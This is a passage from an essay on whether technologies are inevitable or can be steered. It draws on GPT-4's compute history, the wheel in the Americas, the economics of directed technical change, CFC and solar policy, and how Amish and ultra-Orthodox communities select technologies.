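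Suppose ten teams each have a 30 per cent chance of making the same invention within a decade, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. If one team gives up on principle, the chance falls only to 0.96. But if a law, a loss of funding or a change of opinion cuts every team's chance to 3 per cent, it falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26. The teams are still interchangeable, but this change affects all of them instead of one.

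The physicist Richard Seed, who announced in the 1990s that he would clone a human being, said, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf quotes him in *The myth of technological inevitability*, along with a February 2001 magazine cover that promised a human clone within 12 months. The forecast failed, even though Seed was surely right that others were capable of trying.

Merton's later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes discoveries as virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A society may be unable to unlearn the knowledge, but it has some influence over which problems investigators work on.

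### Did GPT-4 follow as soon as it could?

Barnett and his co-authors give a modern example of how quickly an invention follows once it becomes possible. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that the compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) needed for a system like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

A rough calculation supports their date. OpenAI has not published how much computation the training took, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 chip, introduced in May 2020, performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at a third of its top speed, so 25,000 of them would need around three months. At $10,000 each, they would have cost $250 million, or about 4 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2021.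 With the previous chip, a company would have needed about 60,000, worth perhaps a fifth of a year's sales. Buying that many would have been very hard but not strictly impossible, so the starting date could be a year or two earlier, depending on what counts as available.

The two-year gap is still weak evidence for a general law. Compute was the last major prerequisite to arrive, and a wait measured from the last prerequisite will always look short. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design GPT-4 relies on, in 2017. Someone also had to be willing to spend the money. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize essay, that this willingness was not inevitable. He points out that Google gave the transformer away by publishing it and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return.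 He believes such decisions brought advanced AI forward by decades. That is a guess, but without those decisions the gap might well have been longer.

Other inventions took much longer to appear after their parts existed. The scientist Robert Hooke proposed signalling with large symbols watched through telescopes in 1684, but nobody built a working network until Claude Chappe's semaphore towers linked Paris and Lille in 1794. Chappe had a government at war to pay for his towers. The historian Anton Howes has tried to explain why the semaphore telegraph did not come earlier, and Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* lists it among several technologies that seem to have been possible long before anyone made them. One AI system that arrived promptly and one telegraph that arrived a century late don't establish how long inventions usually take to appear.

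### Societies that had no contact

Isolated societies offer a better test because they could not learn of each other's inventions. Barnett and his co-authors rely on the parallels between the Aztecs and the Spanish, and add that separate civilisations independently developed metalworking, the wheel and writing. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but both have a cornea, lens, iris and retina. Kelly similarly argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that technologies on different continents arrived in a set order, though he concedes that nobody can prove it without a time machine.

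Farming is probably the best example of convergence. After the last ice age, people in at least half a dozen regions began to grow crops within several thousand years of one another, and most of these regions had no contact with each other. Some other examples are weaker. Wheeled vehicles probably spread across Europe and Asia from one or a few places, so their use by many societies there isn't evidence of many separate inventions. People did invent writing independently in Mesopotamia and in Mesoamerica, the region that includes Mexico and its southern neighbours, but more than 2,000 years apart.

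Drago's main counterexample is the wheel in the Americas. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures, which he takes to be children's toys, but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised stone roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts. Historians often explain the absence of carts by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs instead of having them pull carts.

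He infers that either societies can choose their priorities or the best technology does not always get invented. The evidence favours the second. There is no record of anyone in Mexico considering and rejecting the cart, and Europeans had wheels for thousands of years before they took up the wheelbarrow in the Middle Ages. The case counts heavily against the idea that useful inventions follow quickly once their parts exist, but it is weaker evidence on whether a society can turn one down on purpose, because overlooking a device is different from declining it.

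A determinist can reply that carts reached Mexico in the end. Drago anticipates this reply and objects that it makes the thesis impossible to refute, and that the carts came from abroad. A society that copies a device from its conquerors has not invented it independently. His other examples include a Greek astronomical calculator from the second century BC, unmatched for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two millennia.

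Critics of the Mechanize essay also argue that history depends on chance. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he or his superiors had believed it, technology might have developed very differently. A less dramatic example is movable type, which printers in China invented about four centuries before Gutenberg. It had much less effect there, partly because written Chinese uses thousands of characters. If the effects of such accidents accumulate, two histories that begin alike will become very different.

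A delay in one country has little lasting effect if another country makes up for it, but a large one if all later work builds on what the first country lacked. Petrov's case also concerns whether civilisation survives, and even under Bostrom's conjecture, a catastrophe could stop research for good.

The fullest defence of premodern evidence comes from a series of essays on technological contingency. In *No True Scotland*, Maas answers the objection that societies which followed unusual paths were not real technological civilisations. One of his cases is Cahokia, a large, hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. If a civilisation is defined by writing, cities and monuments, then the claim that all civilisations converge on those things is circular. Durable remains are also a poor guide to what a society built. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers 400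 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but they burned down and left little for archaeologists to find.

Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes, gave a subtler reply in a later essay, arguing that technical change looks contingent in ancient China or Rome because those societies lacked the steady economic pressure of capitalism. Maas answers that nobody can say which older branches of technology were dead ends, because scholars still disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible. Candidates include coal, dense populations, printing and a culture of improvement. Maas accepts that we can learn more from recent societies resembling our own, but wants the older ones counted as well.

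Large, capable societies have flourished without technologies that now seem basic, and Maas is right that these cases should count as evidence. But they are a poor guide to how long an idea would go unnoticed today, when researchers in thousands of laboratories read the same papers. Lemley, following Mokyr, argues that simultaneous invention becomes more common as access to knowledge spreads. The modern world is closer to one connected society than to a set of isolated ones, which makes each inventor easier to replace but leaves no separate society to compare it with.

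### Major technologies and their details

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy starts from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould thought the result would be radically different. Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology and concludes that path dependence is probably strong but has limits.

For contingency, he argues that the number of possible combinations of technologies is vast and that people have explored them haphazardly. The options they happen to find early attract more effort, which extends their lead. Against it, he notes that few of these combinations may be useful and that people can reach the same regularities of nature by many paths. Unlike biological evolution, people can also look ahead and choose where to search. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details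 of technologies, but suspects that the major ones would eventually turn up in some form.

This is Clancy's judgement, and it fits the evidence better than the Mechanize founders' claim that technologies will come in roughly the same order and the same way, since wartime science diverged within a few years. It also explains why the lists of duplicated inventions are so impressive even though duplication is rare, because the famous inventions are the ones that the most people were trying to make. The weakest part is "eventually". Many people will pursue an idea that looks important in advance, but one whose importance appears only afterwards may wait a very long time, as Clancy points out.

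### When competition decides

Even an inevitable invention may find few users, as a Gizmodo article on the picture phone points out. Determinists must therefore also explain why societies adopt technologies they would rather do without, and the usual explanation is competition.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out this mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that military and economic rivalry selects among societies. Those that adopt effective technology grow, conquer others or are imitated, while the rest are absorbed or change their ways, whatever they would have preferred. Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, its leaders decided they could not stay independent without Western technology, and within about fifty years Japan had railways, a telegraph network and a navy that defeated Russia's.

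Dafoe thought that this pressure varies. It is strongest when rivals can seriously harm one another, when the technology gives a large advantage quickly, and when the rivals can't make an agreement hold. The table shows why with invented numbers. Two countries in the same position each decide whether to develop a technology that both would prefer not to exist. Each figure is the value of the outcome to one country, and higher is better.

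| Situation | Both refuse | It develops alone | It refuses alone | Both develop | Is joint refusal stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry, large and quick advantage | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | No |
| The same, with a certain penalty of 3 for breaking an agreement | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes, if each trusts the other |
| Weak rivalry or small advantage | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes, even without trust |

With strong rivalry and no agreement, each country does better by developing the technology, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if its rival refuses, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival develops. Both therefore develop and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refused. When rivalry is weak or the advantage small, refusing is better whether or not the rival develops. With the penalty for breaking an agreement, neither country gains by cheating if the other complies, but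 each does better to cheat if it expects the other to.

The penalty also has to be likely. If inspectors catch a violation with probability q, a country that develops alone can expect a payoff of 5 − 3q, which is less than 3 only when q is above two-thirds. If inspectors missed half of all violations, the agreement would fail, even though both countries want it to succeed.

Two countries that face the same decision every year can enforce restraint without inspectors' fines, as long as each can see what the other did. Suppose that if one country develops the technology, the other does too from the next year on. Cheating then brings 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, while restraint brings 3 every year. If w is the weight a country gives to each year relative to the one before, restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.5. A country that cares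 at least half as much about next year as about this one will therefore hold back. But if the first country to develop the technology wins outright, its rival can't respond in later years, so the threat of a response no longer deters either country.

Arguments from competition easily become circular. If a society's survival is the only proof that its technology was effective, then effective technology always survives. Maas points out that states with elaborate technology have fallen to rivals who lacked it, and that complex supply chains can leave a state more exposed to a crisis. Drago similarly complains that, under the Mechanize essay's argument, any technology that nobody developed can be said to have offered no decisive advantage. To avoid this circularity, a determinist would have to estimate the size of a technology's advantage before anyone knows who adopted it.

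The table also treats the chance of an agreement as fixed, but people can change it. Humanity coordinates badly at present, but institutions for making and checking promises have improved before. In the 1960s, satellites began to let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos, so they could police a limit that neither would have trusted before. Better inspection raises q, and an early postponement that seems futile may last until q is high enough. But the technology may also become cheaper and easier to hide during that time, which lowers q, so a delay helps only if inspection improves faster than the ways of evading it.

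## How money, prices and rules change what gets invented

A government can change what inventors work on without banning any research. If it taxes coal, or bans the sale of a certain gas after a set date, some of the people who would have improved coal boilers or made that gas more cheaply will find other work more profitable. Economists have measured this effect in several industries.

### Where inventors expect to earn most

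The theory of directed technical change starts from the assumption that inventors go where they expect the highest profit. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy with a clean and a dirty sector, which might be wind power and coal power. In each period every scientist picks a sector. Those who succeed improve a machine by a fixed percentage and earn the profits from it for one period. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

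(η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d).

Here η is the chance of success, p the price of what the sector produces, L the number of workers using its machines, and A the quality those machines have already reached. The constant α is the share of a sector's revenue that goes to machines.

The price term draws inventors towards whatever is expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study which found that inventors made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after oil prices rose. The market term favours the sector with more workers, because more of them will use an improved machine. The last term, the effect of past work, favours the field that is already ahead, because the same effort improves any machine by the same percentage and so adds more quality to a good machine than to a poor one.

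These forces can conflict because the less advanced sector usually has the higher price. The outcome depends on how readily buyers swap one product for the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the relative price of dirty energy rises by 1 per cent, the use of clean energy relative to dirty rises by ε per cent. When ε is above 1, market size and past work outweigh price. Inventors then keep improving coal technology because it is already good, and its lead grows.

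A subsidy can break this pattern. Suppose ε is 3, α is one-third, success is equally likely in both sectors, and dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones. Clean research then earns about 40 per cent as much as dirty research, so a government must add roughly 150 per cent to clean research profits to attract scientists. If it waits until dirty machines are four times as good, it must add about 535 per cent. It must also pay the subsidy for longer. If subsidised clean machines improve by 3 per cent a year while dirty ones do not improve, they need about 23 years to close a twofold gap and 47 to close a fourfold one. Once they have caught up, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can end it.

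Temporary support therefore redirects research for good, but only if the two products are substitutes, and only close substitutes stop dirty production from growing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research after the subsidy ends | Dirty production in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Divided between both sectors | Keeps growing |
| Between 1 and 1/(1−α) | Stays clean | Keeps growing, more slowly |
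| 1/(1−α) or more | Stays clean | Stops growing |

With α at one-third, the threshold for close substitutes is 1.5. Acemoglu and colleagues think energy probably passes it if people can store and transport renewable power efficiently, because electricity from wind does the same work as electricity from coal. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2009, they add that regulation in rich countries alone might be enough if the substitutes are close. Rivalry between states would then be less of a problem, since a country gains little by sticking with a technology that has become the more expensive one.

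### Fuel prices and car patents

The car industry offers a good test because fuel taxes differ between countries and carmakers depend on different markets. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied 3,412 firms and individual patent holders from 1986 to 2005. They counted inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, classifying those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty.

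A change in the world oil price affects every carmaker at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other events that year. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a fuel price for each firm, averaging national prices weighted by where the firm had taken out patents before 1986. For a firm with 20 American patents and 10 German ones, American price changes would count twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Firms facing a 10 per cent higher fuel price took out about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones.

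Past work also affected what firms invented. A firm with a 10 per cent larger stock of clean patents went on to produce about 3 per cent more of them, while for dirty patents the increase was between 5 and 6 per cent. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents did not overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent price rise brought the date forward to 2020. The same price rise achieved much less when the simulation left out the effect of past work, which ties firms to the combustion engine but also speeds up the change once they start on something else.

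The size of the price effect is uncertain. In a check covering 15 years of the data, only one of three statistical methods showed a clear increase in clean patents. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2021) uses patents from 2000 to 2016 and separates fuel taxes from the price before tax. It measures emission standards by how far the average carmaker still had to improve to meet the latest target. The standards had a strong effect on clean patents, particularly for electric and hydrogen vehicles. Taxes seemed to have some effect, and the price before tax had none. This is plausible because governments announce standards years in advance, whereas a high oil price may fall before a carmaker can redesign its vehicles and sell them.

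Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that the standards or taxes reduced dirty invention, although higher pre-tax fuel prices did. Carmakers may have added research on electric cars without cutting their existing research. This matters much more to someone who wants less of a bad technology than to someone who wants more of a good one.

### Why steering costs more later

The directed-change model concerns inventors, but buyers can also commit a society to one technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The article *Path Dependence* gives the similar example of railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when neighbouring railways use the same one.

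Suppose a buyer values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, plus 0.1 for each person who has already adopted that technology. The buyer chooses A unless B leads by more than 20 adopters, because B's extra users are then worth more than A's 2-point advantage. Now suppose half of all buyers are like this, the other half prefer B by the same margin, and they arrive one at a time in random order. At first each buys their favourite. Eventually, after 441 buyers on average, one technology gains a lead of 21 by chance, and everyone chooses it from then on. Economists call this lock-in. B can win this way even if A would have improved faster with the same number of users.

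Until B's lead passes 20, people who already like A buy it without being paid, but after that a government that prefers A has to pay them to buy it. The table shows the cost if every later buyer is the kind who values A at 10, and the government pays each one just enough to choose A until B's lead falls back to 20.

| B's lead when the subsidy begins | Payment to the first buyer | Buyers paid | Total cost |
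|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 120 | 10 | 100 | 505 |

A lead four times as large costs about 92 times as much to reverse, because the government pays more people and pays each of them more. Arthur concluded that lock-in is hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies, and that buyers who try to guess the eventual winner can make it worse. Economists dispute how often markets settle on a clearly inferior technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that such cases are rare, since anyone who can see that another technology is better has a reason to organise the switch.

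Outside the model, lock-in often involves buildings and infrastructure as well as preferences. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of the United States, where mass car ownership led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport. A city that now wants to restore its bus service has to serve suburbs that developers built for people with cars.

Governments rarely know early on what to steer a technology away from. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that are easy to correct later and keeping alternatives available.

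Two products of the American engineer Thomas Midgley show when the Collingridge dilemma applies. In 1928 his team developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. CFCs were safer than the ammonia and sulphur dioxide then in use because they didn't burn or poison people. The dilemma applied to them because nobody in 1928 could have foreseen the danger to the ozone layer, which the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned about in 1974. It didn't apply to Midgley's earlier product, a lead compound that stopped engines from knocking. Everyone knew that lead was poisonous, refinery workers died of it in 1924, and health experts objected. The authorities had this warning in time but let the fuel stay on sale, and the last country to give it up for cars did so in 2021.

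### Replacing CFCs

By 1987, refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and factories all relied on CFCs. That year, governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. Manufacturers then knew that the market for CFCs would shrink and that whoever had a replacement could sell it.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) examined whether the Montreal Protocol led to new research. It compares CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but nothing to do with the ozone layer, so a general boom in chemistry should show up in both groups. According to an earlier version of the paper, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the other molecules after the agreement, and scientific articles rose by 500 per cent. Some of the difference could come from chemists who stopped working on the comparison molecules to work on substitutes,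 which would make the protocol's effect on the total amount of research look larger than it was. The result is still very strong evidence that the protocol changed the direction of research.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) argues that the Montreal Protocol helped bring about the CFC substitutes that made it cheap to comply with. This disputes a common account, in which the protocol succeeded because the chemical industry already had substitutes and governments gave up little by signing. Game theorists tend to predict that countries will sign an environmental agreement only if complying is cheap, but an agreement can itself lower that cost by prompting new inventions. DuPont's history fits this argument. The company looked for alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s, cut the work back when regulation seemed unlikely, and returned to it in the years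 around the agreement.

The replacement for a harmful technology may cause a different harm. Many manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but do trap heat. Some trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce hydrofluorocarbons as well.

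### Patent law and the direction of invention

Taxes and bans target particular technologies, while patent law offers every inventor the same right. But that right is worth more in some industries than in others. A rival can take apart a new machine and copy it, so its inventor needs a patent, whereas the maker of a new food may be able to keep the process secret.

Moser (2005), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, tested whether patent laws affect what people invent. Countries without patent laws have no patent records, so Moser used the catalogues of two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, which list close to 15,000 innovations. Inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on fields where secrecy protected inventions well, such as food processing and scientific instruments. Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the overall amount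 of invention.

Exhibits are an imperfect measure, because organisers chose what to show and a bulky machine is harder to ship than a microscope. Countries without patent laws were also few and small, so some of the pattern may reflect what countries such as Switzerland were already good at. Donges and Selgert (2021) reached a different result on quantity by comparing German states, which had different patent laws until a national law replaced them in 1877. They saw the Prussian law as encouraging competition and the free spread of knowledge, and found that the number of exhibits at world's fairs rose where it was introduced. A patent law may therefore change both the direction and the amount of invention, depending on its terms.

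The fairs are also a reason to be cautious about the studies of cars and CFCs, which rely heavily on patents. Moser (2012) found that 89 per cent of British exhibits in 1851 had no patent, and that inventors patented mostly where others could easily copy their inventions. Modern carmakers patent much more than Victorian exhibitors did, but if a tax led them to patent more of what they would have invented anyway, the data would look the same as if it had led them to invent more.

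### Who paid for cheap solar power

Solar power is the favourite example of advocates of steering. Drago describes it as a technology that investors and governments sustained while it could not compete. In 1954 Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated a silicon cell that turned about 6 per cent of sunlight into electricity. The cell cost far too much for ordinary use, but the American space programme needed power where nobody could deliver fuel, and satellites carried solar cells from 1958. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and Japanese governments paid for research on cells for use on the ground, and Japan later subsidised rooftop panels.

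Germany then created a mass market for solar panels. A 2000 law guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the price of ordinary electricity, and German electricity customers paid for it through their bills. Chinese companies built factories to meet the demand, with cheap credit and help from local governments, and China later subsidised solar power at home. No single government planned the whole sequence. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet stresses that the leading role passed from one country to another.

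The usual summary of the result is a learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. If the rate is r, the price after d doublings is (1 − r)^d times what it was. Estimates for solar panels are mostly between 20 and 25 per cent. At those rates, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in total production, would cut the price to between 6 and 11 per cent of its starting level. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (International Renewable Energy Agency, 2025) puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, down from about 42 cents in 2010. The 2024 figure was 41 per cent lower than for the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative, but it leaves out most of the cost of supplying power when the sun isn't shining.

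People buy more solar panels when the price falls for other reasons, so a learning rate does not prove that buying panels made them cheap. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) divides the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012 among its causes. Public and private research contributed most over the whole period, but after 2001 the savings from larger factories came close to matching it. Companies probably would not have built those factories, or paid for so much of the research, without the markets that subsidies created. This history is good evidence that sustained public money can make one technology cheap decades before private investors would have. But it is one success chosen in hindsight, and governments have also spent large sums on energy technologies that never became competitive, such as fast breeder reactors.

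Renewables produced about 32 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the think tank Ember, and solar alone produced about 7 per cent. Drago writes that renewables now supply close to half, but that is roughly their share of generating capacity. Their share of electricity is lower because solar panels and wind turbines run for only part of the day. The world also burned a record amount of coal in 2024.

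### Steering technologies that do not exist yet

In all of these cases the unwanted technology was already in use. People could see smog or measure the ozone layer, and look for a substitute. That is much easier than forgoing a technology nobody has made yet, whose harms are conjecture and which may have no substitute. The theory doesn't cover forgoing a technology in advance either. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a fixed number of scientists always work in one sector or the other, and that the quality of dirty machines never declines. Their model can therefore represent a society that stops improving coal technology, but not one that never had it.

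The ban on CFCs came closest to giving up a technology, but the knowledge of how to make them survived. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, years after production should have ended, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell once the Chinese authorities acted. Even with good substitutes available, the phase-out still needed monitoring and enforcement three decades after governments agreed to it.

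Some researchers aim more modestly to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that reduce it. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies, such as a reactor's containment building, make a risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people against it. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less risk. Bostrom suggested a similar principle two decades earlier. It is compatible with his view that people will eventually obtain every important capability, because even then it matters a good deal whether the vaccine or the engineered virus comes first.

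Drago argues that the order in which technologies are invented is open to choice, because people can build a bigger shield without first building a bigger arrow. He would apply the idea to AI by developing systems that help workers before systems that replace them. He thinks this has to happen soon, while most people still earn enough to be valuable customers for such tools.

Shields and arrows have little in common, but many modern defences share prerequisites with the thing they defend against. Researchers usually have to grow a virus to test a vaccine against it, and a program that finds software flaws for owners to repair will also find them for an attacker. Suppose a dangerous technology and its defence both depend on a discovery that is six years away. After that, the dangerous technology needs four more years and the defence seven, so people are unprotected from year 10 to year 13.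 If a funder halves the time to the discovery, both arrive three years sooner, and if a government delays it, both arrive later, but the gap is three years in either case. Only a change to the steps the two do not share can close it, either by cutting the defence's seven years to four or by adding three years to the dangerous technology's four.

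## Communities that select their own technology

The Old Order Amish have spent more than a century deciding which inventions to adopt, without subsidies or taxes and with hardly any written rules. They are Christians of Swiss and Alsatian origin who baptise adults rather than infants, and outsiders know them mainly for their horses and buggies. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* reports that more than 300,000 of them lived in the United States and Canada by 2015. One Amish man who told Nolt he wanted no part of mobile phones holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machine tools. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* describes this as selective use. Most Amish reject television but readily buy gas grills and shop tools.

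### How an Amish church decides

Nolt, who wrote the scholarly study *The Amish* (2013) with Donald Kraybill and Karen Johnson-Weiner, explains that the decision usually rests with the church district, a congregation of roughly 16 to 20 households. There are nearly 2,200 districts and no national body above them. Twice a year, before communion, members review their Ordnung, a code of conduct that few districts write down. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants a change. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change or ignore it while it spreads.

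Amish churches care less about whether a device saves time than about what it will do to the community. According to Boyer (2008), they ask whether it will strengthen or weaken the bonds between members. Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, describes a stricter test, in which a technology must actively support values such as humility, equality and simplicity. Kraybill explains in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* that the ban on owning cars is meant to keep people travelling locally by horse, so that they meet face to face. Members may still hire a driver, because asking for a ride keeps them dependent on other people. Churches are strictest about schools and homes, where children grow up, and more lenient about workshops and building sites.

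In The Technium's *Amish Hackers* (2009), Kevin Kelly describes how the Amish typically test a new technology. A member who likes gadgets asks his bishop if he may try one. The bishop agrees, provided the man gives it up if it harms him or others, and then family and neighbours watch what happens. Some Amish tried credit cards, probably for their businesses at first. Several fell into debt, their relatives had to rescue them, and the elders ruled against the cards.

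Kelly generalises from his own visits and describes a more orderly process than Nolt does. According to Nolt, a district may forbid telephones in the house without deciding how far away they must be. Members experiment, and after some months or years the church either gets used to the result or asks them to pull back.

According to *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003), new members promise to obey the congregation and its Ordnung for life. The church can excommunicate those who break the promise, and the other members then shun them. This is a heavy penalty, but a church that uses it against a large minority may lose them altogether.

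### The telephone

Bell's telephone service reached Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1879, and competition grew rapidly after the company's main patents expired in 1893. Umble counts 14 telephone companies founded in the surrounding county between 1898 and 1912. Some farmers ran their own lines along barbed-wire fences. Amish families joined party lines, on which several households shared a wire and could hear one another's calls.

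Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account of what went wrong with the telephone. Two women were gossiping on the phone about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Most families disconnected theirs in 1910. Others refused and left, and the church lost a fifth of its members. The group that left, later known as the Beachy Amish, attributes the split more to a dispute over shunning, so the telephone may not have been the only cause. The Beachy Amish went on to accept cars, tractors and mains electricity. Their departure probably made it easier for the Old Order to refuse later technologies, because many of the people most likely to object had gone.

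The Old Order Mennonites, neighbours with similar beliefs, made a different rule about telephones. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning them and in 1905 forbade members to hold shares in telephone companies. Two years later his most conservative deacon begged him not to split the church, and Martin let everyone except the clergy keep their telephones.

The Amish limited telephone calls without giving them up entirely. Families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, where the walk discouraged idle chat, and businesspeople later moved telephones closer to their shops. Some Amish shops still advertise the half hour each morning when the owner will be by an outdoor telephone. In *thoughtful deliberations on technology*, the text of a 1999 magazine report, an Amish man explains that the Amish don't want to become people who interrupt a conversation at home to answer a call.

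Mobile phones reopened the question in the early 1990s, when Amish builders were working on sites that had no landlines. In an anecdote Kelly heard, the first two builders who asked about the phones were told by the bishops to keep them in their hired drivers' vans. Nolt thinks mobile phones would probably have been more widely accepted if they had remained simple telephones. But the phones gained cameras and, especially after 2007, fast internet access, which the Amish already regarded as forbidden. Some districts have adopted a box that carries calls over the mobile network to an ordinary cordless handset, with no texting or internet. In exchange, members who owned mobile phones gave them up.

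Other Amish settlements set different limits. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones had been fairly common for at least a decade by 2015. The much stricter Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into any telephone, but ask neighbours to make calls for them.

Evasion is also common. Amish people told a newspaper that all their young people had mobile phones, according to the website Peaceful Societies (2007). Many of the young had not yet joined the church, so they had broken no vow. But when parents in Lancaster invited a speaker to warn teenagers about smartphones in 2014, many of the parents had mobile phones themselves. A church can enforce a ban on cars much more easily because cars are harder to hide than phones.

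### Inventing around the power line

Amish objections to mains electricity are mostly about the appliances it brings into the home, rather than electricity itself. Nolt explains that a household with a socket in every room has in effect already agreed to whatever plugs into it. Without the mains, a church can judge each device first and then find a way to power it, such as batteries for clocks or propane for refrigerators. The ban works because all mains appliances depend on the same supply, but, as is usual with such bans, it also rules out appliances that nobody objects to.

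Amish mechanics have made it easier to do without electric motors by running machines on compressed air. In a furniture workshop Kelly visited, a diesel engine drove a compressor, which filled a large tank with air, and pipes carried the air to sanders, saws and drills. Other workshops buy ordinary blenders and sewing machines and replace the electric motors with air-driven ones. Kelly also met a strict Mennonite who drove a buggy and had no telephone, but whose 14-year-old daughter ran a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine that made parts for air motors to within a thousandth of an inch.

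*We're becoming a bit more Amish*, from CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, explains why churches accepted such tools. Amish carpenters could not compete without powered tools, and if their shops had closed, members would have had to work for outsiders, away from the community. Building their own sanders also let them remain visibly different. According to MIT Technology Review, the ban has also encouraged ingenuity in hydraulic and compressed-air devices, and these are often more energy-efficient than electric motors. That is doubtful for compressed air, because a compressor loses much of its energy as heat.

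Amish church rules have given people a reason to invent things, as emission standards for cars did. The air-powered blender is a modest example, since air motors and blenders both already existed. In *Amish Workarounds*, Ems found that Amish business owners in northern Indiana devised complicated arrangements to obey their churches and still compete. Some manufacturers also design products for Amish buyers, such as a word processor that cannot go online.

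These inventions can also undo a rule. An inverter turns the current from a battery into the kind mains appliances use. The Amish adopted inverters for approved equipment, but Peaceful Societies, summarising Wetmore, notes that the same current could run a television or a computer. A church that relied on the lack of a power line to keep such devices out now has to forbid them one by one.

### A phone approved by rabbis

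Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who look to rabbis for rulings on much of daily life, faced the same problem with mobile phones but had far more buying power. In the mid-2000s, leading rabbis set up a committee that asked mobile operators for a phone that could only make and receive calls. Mirs, a Motorola subsidiary, launched one in 2005 by disabling text messages and internet access on an existing handset. Larger operators soon followed, and the approved models carried the committee's stamp.

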